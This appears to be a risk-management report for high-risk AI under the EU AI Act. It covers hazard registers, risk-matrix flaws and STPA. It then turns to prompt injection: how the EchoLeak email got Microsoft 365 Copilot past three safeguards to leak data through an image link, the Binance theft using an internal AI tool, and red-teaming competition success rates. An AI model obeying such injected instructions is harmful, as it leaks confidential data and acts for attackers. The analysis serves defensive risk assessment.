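| Harm | Disclosure of personal data, in breach of a fundamental right | AESIA |
| Initial risk | Probability 3 × impact 4 = 12 | AESIA |
| Reason for the score | The training database has no access control and no protection against outside attackers | AESIA |
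| Highest acceptable risk | 4 | AESIA |
| Control | Role-based access control, which gives each user only the rights that their job requires | AESIA |
| Test | Try to open and export the data from an account in each role; any wrongful success fails the test | Invented |
| Residual risk | Probability 1 × impact 4 = 4, accepted | AESIA; the split is inferred |
| Owner | Head of data engineering | Invented |
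| Next review | In six months, or after any change to the roles, database or model | Invented |

The hazard in this example is a leak by the data owner, who presumably needs access to do the job. Role-based access control keeps other people out but may do little to stop the owner. It also doesn't establish how well the database withstands outside attackers, which was part of the reason for the initial score. AESIA nevertheless assumes that the control cuts the score from 12 to 4. A real register should not record that reduction until the test result is available.

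The guide's suggestions for measuring controls are of limited help here because most of them are counts. For example, it suggests counting detections of malicious training data. That count can rise because the detector has improved or because attackers are trying more often, and it doesn't include attacks that went undetected.

### Singapore's register for agents

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which comes partly from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, deals with the gap in AESIA's component list. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present it in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. It covers an agent's components and design, but also its capabilities, meaning the actions it can carry out on its own, such as running code, searching the internet, making payments and sending official messages.

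Khoo and colleagues give two reasons for starting from capabilities rather than individual tools. Many tools do the same thing, so a separate rule for each search engine would soon be out of date. A single tool can also do many things, such as reading code and changing it.

Each risk in an ARC register must have a source in the agent (a component, design feature or capability), a way of failing and a harmful result. The failure may come from the agent itself, an attacker or a faulty tool. One entry is prompt injection through malicious websites, where an attacker manipulates the agent's internet access.

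The framework ranks controls by importance in three levels. An organisation must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 controls, and is advised to add Level 2 controls to high-risk systems. This is clearer than AESIA's annex, from which providers choose the controls that fit. But Article 9(5) puts design first rather than ranking controls by importance.

Khoo and colleagues rate each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and set a separate minimum for each score. They try this on an imaginary research assistant that searches the web and writes reports. Of its 38 applicable risks, ten reach both minimums (3 for impact and 4 for likelihood), and these ten lead to 17 controls. An imaginary coding agent, which can also run code and manage files, has 48 applicable risks. Its company sets a lower minimum for likelihood, and 25 of the 48 risks reach both minimums.

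The method keeps the list short, but its separate minimums for impact and likelihood can remove the wrong risks. In the research assistant's register, a risk with impact 5 and likelihood 3 would drop out, while one with impact 3 and likelihood 4 would stay. A provider of a high-risk system could use the minimums to decide what to work on first, but not to drop hazards from the register.

Khoo and colleagues also suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This removes fanciful entries, but it could exclude foreseeable hazards that have not yet occurred, which Article 9 also covers.

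For a high-risk agent, the two approaches work best together. ARC is better for finding what an agent could do wrong, while AESIA's guide lists the relevant fundamental rights, with an example of how an AI system might violate each.

### How far to trust the score

AESIA calls scoring a "qualitative and subjective exercise" and asks for consistency rather than numerical accuracy. But the score decides whether a provider needs another control, so an inaccurate score can lead to the wrong decision.

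The guide attaches no frequencies to "unlikely", "probable" and "very likely". Suppose a provider defines "unlikely" as a chance below 1% a year and "probable" as 1% to 10%. A leak with impact 4 and a 1.1% chance is "probable", so it scores 2 × 4 = 8, which is unacceptable. A minor improvement lowers the chance to 0.9%. The score halves to 4 and the provider can accept the risk, although the chance of a leak has fallen by only 18%. A much better control then cuts the chance ninetyfold, to 0.01%, but the score stays at 4.

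The scale also fails for the worst harms. A critical impact scores at least 5, even when it is as unlikely as the scale allows. With a risk appetite of 4, no control that only lowers the probability could make such a risk acceptable. An insulin pump always carries some small chance of a fatal overdose, so its maker would have to raise the appetite, abandon the product or understate the harm by scoring a death as 4.

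Scores can even put two hazards in the wrong order. For example, a simple risk matrix might sort hazards into a grid with two levels of probability and two of severity. Probabilities above 0.1 and severities above 100 count as high.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 (low) | 1,000 (high) | 90 | Medium |
| B | 0.11 (high) | 110 (high) | 12.1 | High |

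Hazard A is more than seven times as large as hazard B, but a provider that follows the ratings would deal with B first.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. The errors are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as is common in practice, and a matrix can then do worse than random choice. Cox advised using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind each rating.

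Some of the replies are attempts to repair the matrix. In *Improving risk matrices* (2012), Levine proposed logarithmic scales, on which each level might be ten times the one below. If the provider adds the two levels instead of multiplying them, hazards A and B tie, because A is one level higher in severity and B is one level higher in probability. A hazard ranked below another can still carry the greater risk, but by no more than a factor of ten, provided that the top and bottom levels are not open-ended. Duijm, in *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), suggested plotting hazards on continuous axes in some cases, which removes the jumps at the boundaries between levels.

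Neither repair helps if people disagree about the inputs. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), Ball and Watt asked people to rate hazards in public leisure activities. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and still differed widely after long reflection.

A risk matrix seems reasonable for a first sorting of 50 hazards into urgent and less urgent ones, because a company often has no good figures at the start. It is a weak basis for accepting a risk, so the register should record the estimate behind each score, such as "two leaks in 1,000 test runs, each exposing about 40 people", and the provider should base its final decision on that estimate. The provider can usually estimate the probability of a technical failure by testing, but severity will often remain a matter of judgement when the harm is to someone's rights.

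### Finding the hazards that nobody listed

Better scoring does not help with a hazard that is missing from the register. Teams often build their registers by brainstorming what might break, which works poorly for harms that occur even when every part functions as intended.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed for such cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the method, and she and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback coming back up. For each command, they identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe, then work out how those circumstances could arise.

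AESIA's imaginary insulin pump is a convenient example. It measures blood sugar and other signs, predicts the trend and delivers insulin automatically. STPA asks about four ways in which that action could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the insulin pump |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | The pump gives no insulin although blood sugar is high and rising. |
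| The controller acts when it should not | The pump gives a dose although blood sugar is already low. |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pump gives a mealtime dose an hour after the meal. |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump keeps delivering insulin after blood sugar has returned to normal. |

Next, the analysts look for causes of the second type. Suppose a patient notices a high reading, loses patience and injects insulin by hand. The pump has no record of the injection and delivers its own dose for the same reading. The patient's blood sugar then falls dangerously low. The sensor was accurate, the prediction was reasonable given the data, and the pump delivered the dose it had calculated. A team that examined how each component might fail, one at a time, could easily miss this.

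For an agent, tool calls are the obvious control actions to examine. Suppose the promotion system can write salary changes to the payroll. It sends a change and the payroll software makes it, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again and the employee receives two rises. Asking the same questions uncovers an agent that writes the change before a manager has approved it. Khoo and colleagues list risks from combinations of capabilities among those likely to remain after the usual controls. STPA offers a way to look for these risks because it traces how one action affects the next.

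The evidence for STPA in AI is promising but thin. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied it to three kinds of AI system, based on linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative language-model architecture. They found that the main steps carried over with a few adaptations. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions from an existing safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. He concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

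Both are worked applications, and neither compares the results of separate teams analysing the same system. Such comparisons come from older industries. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything the traditional methods found and more, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. But Leveson and Thomas advocate the method, so independent trials on AI agents would be stronger evidence.

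STPA also takes time, and its results depend on the diagram. If the analysts leave the patient's insulin pen out of the diagram, they will not find the double dose. The method does not estimate probabilities, which Article 9 requires, so its findings still have to go into the register for testing and evaluation.

It does supply a precise requirement to test. "The agent changes a salary before a manager has approved it" becomes a rule that the payroll software must reject any change without a matching approval. The double rise leads to another rule, that the software must carry out each approved change only once. Engineers can check both rules by sending the forbidden requests directly to the payroll software, without involving the language model.

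## Attacks on deployed assistants: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Binance

Attackers can exploit AI tools that large companies already use. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, disclose a company's internal data. The flaw is well documented, and there is no sign that it harmed a customer. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and used one of its own AI tools in the theft. Binance has published little about the tool's role.

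### From an email to an outgoing request

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software looks up relevant emails and files and adds their text to the prompt given to the model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model answer questions about documents that were not in its training data, but it can also put emails from strangers in the same prompt as confidential files.

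Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*, based on Aim's disclosure. The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material. The model then followed the instructions and wrote sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The chat window automatically requested the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

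Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything, although the employee did have to use Copilot. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Such leaks are possible when an assistant has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, a combination the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) noted that researchers had already found similar attacks in a dozen products.

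### Why Copilot's safeguards failed

Microsoft had foreseen parts of this attack. Copilot had three relevant safeguards, and the researchers found a way past each of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that screened incoming text | To block text that tries to give the model instructions | The email read like a normal business request to its human recipient. |
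| A filter on Copilot's answers | To remove links to outside websites | The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed another. |
| A list of approved websites for the chat window | To stop the window from loading images from anywhere else | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on. |

The researchers studied the safeguards and combined the methods that worked into an attack that got past all of them. A risk register that multiplied the safeguards' failure rates would have badly understated the risk from this kind of attacker. If each of three safeguards independently stopped 90% of attacks, the register would list the risk as one in 1,000, but that figure assumes that attackers try only once and do not learn.

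Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot's context in some situations. The second change seems more robust, since it removes the malicious text itself instead of one way of exploiting it. But it makes Copilot less useful for anyone who relies on outside emails for work.

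SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral write, more cautiously, that there was no evidence of exploitation. Their wording is preferable because the attack was designed so that the victim would not notice it, although Microsoft could presumably search its own records.

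Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production. This slightly overstates what was a demonstration by researchers, and the hazard was older. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product that a researcher disclosed to Microsoft in February 2024. Microsoft fixed it that July, about six months before Aim reported EchoLeak. The earlier attack also used an email to make Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox, but the victim had to click a link to send it out. EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click.

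*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. A provider should not copy either score into the severity column of its hazard register, because the scale rates the effect on a computer system, not how many people's data leaks or how the leak would affect them.

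### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a database command, an attacker can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the surname separately. The database then treats whatever was typed as a name, even if it looks like a command.

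David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains why this cure is not available for language models. In its example of a recruitment system, the developer's instruction to score a CV goes into the same prompt as the CV's text. The model processes both as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. No part of the sequence is reserved for data, so a hidden line in the CV telling the model to approve the candidate influences the prediction in the same way as the developer's instruction.

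Developers can make the attack harder by marking where the CV begins and ends, training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, or adding a detector for suspicious text. David C argues that all of these try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model does not inherently make. The marks around the CV are themselves tokens in the sequence, so they make the model less likely to follow the hidden line but cannot rule it out. Blocking known phrases is weaker because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

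Reddy and Gujral write that a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak, and they suggest labelling outside text and telling the model not to follow commands in it. Such labels would probably have made the attack more difficult, but they are not a hard separation if the model enforces them.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. The sender of the EchoLeak email could not open the company's files, but Copilot could. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whom it is acting for. A language model cannot reliably make that check, because the evidence about who wrote what reaches it as text.

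David C writes in some passages that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated, and in another that the risk cannot be. The weaker claim is better supported, because the argument is about how current models work, and a different design might keep commands and data apart. The difference hardly matters for a provider that has to release a product now. The provider can measure how often attacks on a particular model succeed, as the organisers of a public competition have done, but a low rate in a test doesn't guarantee that later attacks will fail.

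### What Binance has disclosed

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October 2026 attributed the theft to the compromised laptop of an engineer who helps deploy and run its software. A fuller report followed on 3 November, which AsiaOne summarises in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The sum in that headline is in Singapore dollars.

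The attack began in June, when an employee on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. The team develops the systems that hold Binance's cryptocurrency. Binance noticed, replaced the device and changed the credentials, but the breach had already exposed the roles of this employee and others on the team. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive by video, and downloaded malicious code as a result.

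On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer "plus an internal AI tool", in AsiaOne's words, to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. During the theft, Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations, which slowed its response.

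Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total, and the company says it is repaying every affected customer. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

None of these accounts explains how the attackers got the AI tool to work for them. Binance is withholding some technical details so that other criminals cannot use them, and it expects an independent review of its findings, according to *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, a 3 November report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The attackers may have used prompt injection, or they may simply have operated the tool from the engineer's account. If the tool only did what it would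 have done for the engineer, "hijacked" would be the wrong word.

A filter against hidden instructions does not stop an attacker who has logged in with an employee's stolen account, but limiting which computers the tool can reach helps against both prompt injection and stolen accounts. A provider should therefore give "someone uses the agent through a stolen account" its own entry in the hazard register, separate from prompt injection.

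The tool's contribution to the theft is just as unclear. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, argues that the victim's own AI was the only new element, and that the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, were familiar. "None of it required a model," Segal says. This seems right about those steps, but Segal has no more access to the withheld details than other outsiders. The attackers might have reached the two developers without the tool, or the tool might have saved them weeks.

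The attackers could take $6.3 billion because of what the developers' computers and credentials gave them access to, so the figure does not measure the harm that a hijacked AI tool can do. Most of the loss also seems to have fallen on Binance itself, and the draft European standard on risk management does not count a provider's own losses. The attackers' route is more useful to the recruitment agent's provider than the sum, because an AI tool inside a company can help an attacker move from one employee's computer to another's.

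Segal points out that an engineer at any company who suspects that a job interview was fake has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job. Segal doesn't claim that this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. A recruiter who has tried to jailbreak the CV assistant and then sees it behave strangely has a similar reason to say nothing. Since the provider depends on deployers' reports for its post-market monitoring, it would do well to suggest the same promise in its instructions for use.

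### What follows for the register

Article 9 covers "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, and prompt injection is now both. Microsoft had fixed an email attack on Copilot by July 2024, EchoLeak became public in June 2025, and six months later the NCSC used a doctored CV as its example of prompt injection. Copilot is a general office assistant and may not itself be high-risk, but the recruitment agent also uses a language model to read text written by strangers, so its provider could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

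To judge severity, David C recommends asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The answer depends much more on the tools than on the model:

| What the agent can do while it reads a CV | Worst plausible result of a hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| Read that CV and give it a score | The author gets an undeserved interview, perhaps at another applicant's expense. |
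| Also read every other applicant's file | Private details turn up in a summary for recruiters who should not see them. |
| Also send email to any address | A stranger receives the data of every applicant. |
| Also run programs on colleagues' computers | The attacker gains a foothold in the employer's network. |

Limiting an agent's tools usually reduces exposure more than improving its filter does. Suppose that 1% of doctored CVs succeed and that a successful one leaks all 20,000 files the agent can open. Each doctored CV then exposes 200 files on average. A better filter that stops nine in ten of the attacks that now succeed reduces the average to 20. If the provider instead keeps the old filter but lets the agent open only the file of the applicant whose CV it is reading, a successful attack exposes only the attacker's own file.

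The provider also has to find every way data can leave the system, and a list of tools is not enough for that. Copilot could not send email on its own, but data could still leave through an image in its answer. The register should therefore cover anything that makes a computer contact an outside address, including links, images and previews. Such a route can be simple to close. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Losing clickable links seems a minor drawback for a tool that ranks applicants.

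Some data leaks are invisible to the deployer. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research function that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, resembled EchoLeak, but the outgoing request came from the service's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. When an agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider has to keep the logs that would reveal such a leak. David C advises recording tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output, and examining failed calls closely, because attackers usually need several attempts before an attack works.

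David C relays a simple permissions rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A job applicant may not open other applicants' files or send email in the employer's name, so the agent should not be able to do either while it reads the applicant's CV. More elaborate designs, such as CaMeL, attach permissions to the data.

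Taken literally, though, the rule would also stop the agent from scoring CVs, because no applicant may decide their own score. The risk of a manipulated ranking therefore remains however few tools the agent has. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The risk might be tolerable in CV screening if a recruiter reads each shortlisted CV and replaces unsuitable applicants. This check fails if the agent reads several CVs in one prompt, because a hidden instruction in one could lower the scores of the others, and the recruiter would never see the applicants pushed off the shortlist. The provider can prevent this by having the agent score each CV in a separate prompt, with no memory of the others.

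## A public competition to attack AI agents

A provider that needs a figure for prompt injection in its hazard register can start with public tests of the models that commercial agents use. Attack success rates in these tests range from below 1% to above 90%, partly because the tests measure different things.

### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 language models. More than 62,000 succeeded.

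Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, simulated tools and some rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and a rule against looking up anyone except the current user. Participants had to make it disclose another patient's records, without knowing which model they were attacking. AI judges assessed the results first, and human experts reviewed appeals.

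Participants could attack directly, by chatting with the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in data such as a log file. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often:

| What the attacker made the agent do | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
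| Adopt an objective that conflicts with its rules | 7.0% | No figure |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The two columns may not cover the same mix of scenarios, so the exact ratios mean little. But the gap is large in every category that has both figures. The recruitment agent is exposed to the type of attack that succeeds more often, because CVs reach it as data.

Zou and colleagues calculated the 12.7% success rate for all attacks together by dividing successes by user sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in one session. Per attempt, the rate was 3.4%, or 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. A provider that measured 3.4% per attempt on its own agent and compared it with the 12.7% would wrongly conclude that its agent was almost four times as robust as the agents in the competition.

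Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers had targeted. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% with ten. These attacks had all worked before, so the rates apply to someone who already has a collection of proven attacks, and a beginner would need longer.

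### The successor competition

Gray Swan held a second competition in late 2025, this time only for indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

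Attackers succeeded in 3.2% of attempts overall. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The overall rate is close to the 3.4% of the first competition, but comparing the two is a poor measure of progress, since the models had changed and the attackers' task was harder.

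Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have less information, but "upper bound" is still too strong. The rates average over all attempts, including first drafts and those by beginners, while a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so one skilled attacker could do much better than the average.

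The competition has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on "production agent harnesses". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its tool calls. Providers should learn more about finished products from this contest, because a harness can block a model's harmful tool call.

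### Whether larger models held out better

Larger models were not reliably more secure. Zou and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored much better on tests of ability, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two had similar abilities. More reasoning time made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant to attack but hardly helped o3-mini.

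The second competition had similar results. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between models' attack success rates and their scores on a test of graduate-level science questions (r = −0.31), but it was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the correlation would have had to reach about −0.55 to be significant, so more capable models could still be moderately more resistant to attack. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models did resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than size, and a provider should check a model's test results instead of assuming that the most capable model is the safest. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards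 and Innovation (CAISI) also suggests using such comparisons to choose a model.

### Attacks that work on several models

Attackers can often reuse an attack on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks from the second competition and tried them on every model. Of these, the 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in the first competition, and also found that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses.

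Some attacks needed only small changes to work in other scenarios and against other models. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Because attacks can transfer between models, limiting the number of applications gives the recruitment agent's provider less protection. An applicant can send only a few CVs to one employer and learns little from a rejection, but can practise on another model for as long as necessary and then submit the version that worked.

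### What the developers report

AI developers publish "system cards" that report safety tests of each new model, and many now cover prompt injection. The card for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a section on it, according to the contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has one.

The figures below are for slightly earlier models from the same two developers. The technology site VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Claude Fable 5. The GPT-6 Sol figures come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which gives them as robustness scores of 99.99% and 97.13%.

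| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without extra safeguards |
| | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without extra safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Direct injection | 0.01% |
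| | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The Opus 4.6 results show that an agent's resistance to attack depends heavily on its task. A provider could truthfully advertise that the model resisted every attack in one setting, then use it to operate a recruitment website through its graphical interface, where more than one attack in six succeeded at the first attempt.

Like the agents in the first competition, GPT-6 Sol was far weaker against indirect attacks than against direct ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had the same weakness, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

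The Fable 5 figure of 0.41% is encouraging under either reading, but the two readings imply very different levels of risk. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very robust. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. A provider has to establish what such a figure measures before entering it in its hazard register.

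A newer model can also do worse than an older one on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. But it scored between two earlier Anthropic models on tests of safety in coding and computer use. A provider that moves to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra should therefore use the results for that exact version and repeat its own tests.

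### New attacks and repeated attempts

Testing an AI agent only against known attacks can badly understate the risk. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) showed this in January 2025 with an agent based on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters hidden instructions while doing a routine task.

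The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI then worked with British testers to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on one group of tasks and measured them on another, so that an attack could not score well merely by fitting the tasks it came from. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, though only the attackers' effort had changed. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated workplaces, which they were not designed for.

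CAISI also looked at five attacks separately, including ones that made the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, run a malicious program, or steal and delete a user's largest files before demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57% but varied widely between attacks. Running the malicious program had both a high success rate and severe consequences, which the average doesn't show. A hazard register therefore needs a separate rate for each hazard. For example, hidden text might often improve an applicant's score but almost never open another applicant's file, and an average would understate the first risk and overstate the second.

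Finally, CAISI tried each attack 25 times, because a language model can respond differently to identical input. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### Attacks spread over several turns

In the second Gray Swan competition, an attacker could send only one message. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested a slower attack, in which a simulated office worker asks an agent for a series of harmless edits and then for a dangerous one. The recruitment agent might first tidy a hiring procedure, then update the list of approvers, and finally delete the rule that a person must confirm each rejection.

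The benchmark has 157 such conversations of up to 20 turns, some of them harmless controls. Bisconti and colleagues linked scenarios to the high-risk areas in Annexes I and III of the AI Act where relevant. The agent can list, read and write files, and an attack counts as successful only if a file ends up in a state defined beforehand as unsafe. The agent's wording, whether a polite refusal or alarming language, does not affect the result.

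Across nine models, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 20.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9% against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Haiku 4.5 had failed in only 1.3% of attempts in the second Gray Swan competition, but that competition tested hidden instructions, whereas in these attacks the user openly makes the dangerous request. A good result on hidden instructions is therefore weak evidence of safety against other hazards. The 44.4% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the gradual approach, because some models might have made the same dangerous edit if the user had asked for it at once.

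Under Article 9, this is closer to foreseeable misuse by a deployer's staff than to an outside attack. The provider would need a separate register entry for it, and a filter for suspicious CVs would not prevent it.

The harness made a large difference for some models. When GPT-5.3 ran in a version of OpenAI's Codex harness, its attack success rate was only 3.8%, but the agent also did less of the harmless work. An agent that never edits a file would have an attack success rate of 0%, so a provider should also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed in the same test.

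### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2% and k = 100, this is about 87%.

Even if every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. After n failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on that rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n when n is large. If 300 attempts all fail, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the provider would need 5,841 attempts without a success.

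Both calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. When a test mixes easy and hard targets, they overstate the effect of repetition. In CAISI's tests, the success rate reached only 80% after 25 attempts, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have brought it to practically 100%. One possible explanation is that a fifth of the cases were immune and attacks on the rest succeeded about 71% of the time, which would produce both figures. The pattern was similar when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. Starting from 17.8%, the formula predicts more than 99% after 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200.

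Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker whose chance stays at 1% has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance, so that the chances run from 1% to 20%, the chance of at least one success rises to 90%. A provider that measured only the first attempt and applied the formula would understate this risk by a factor of five.

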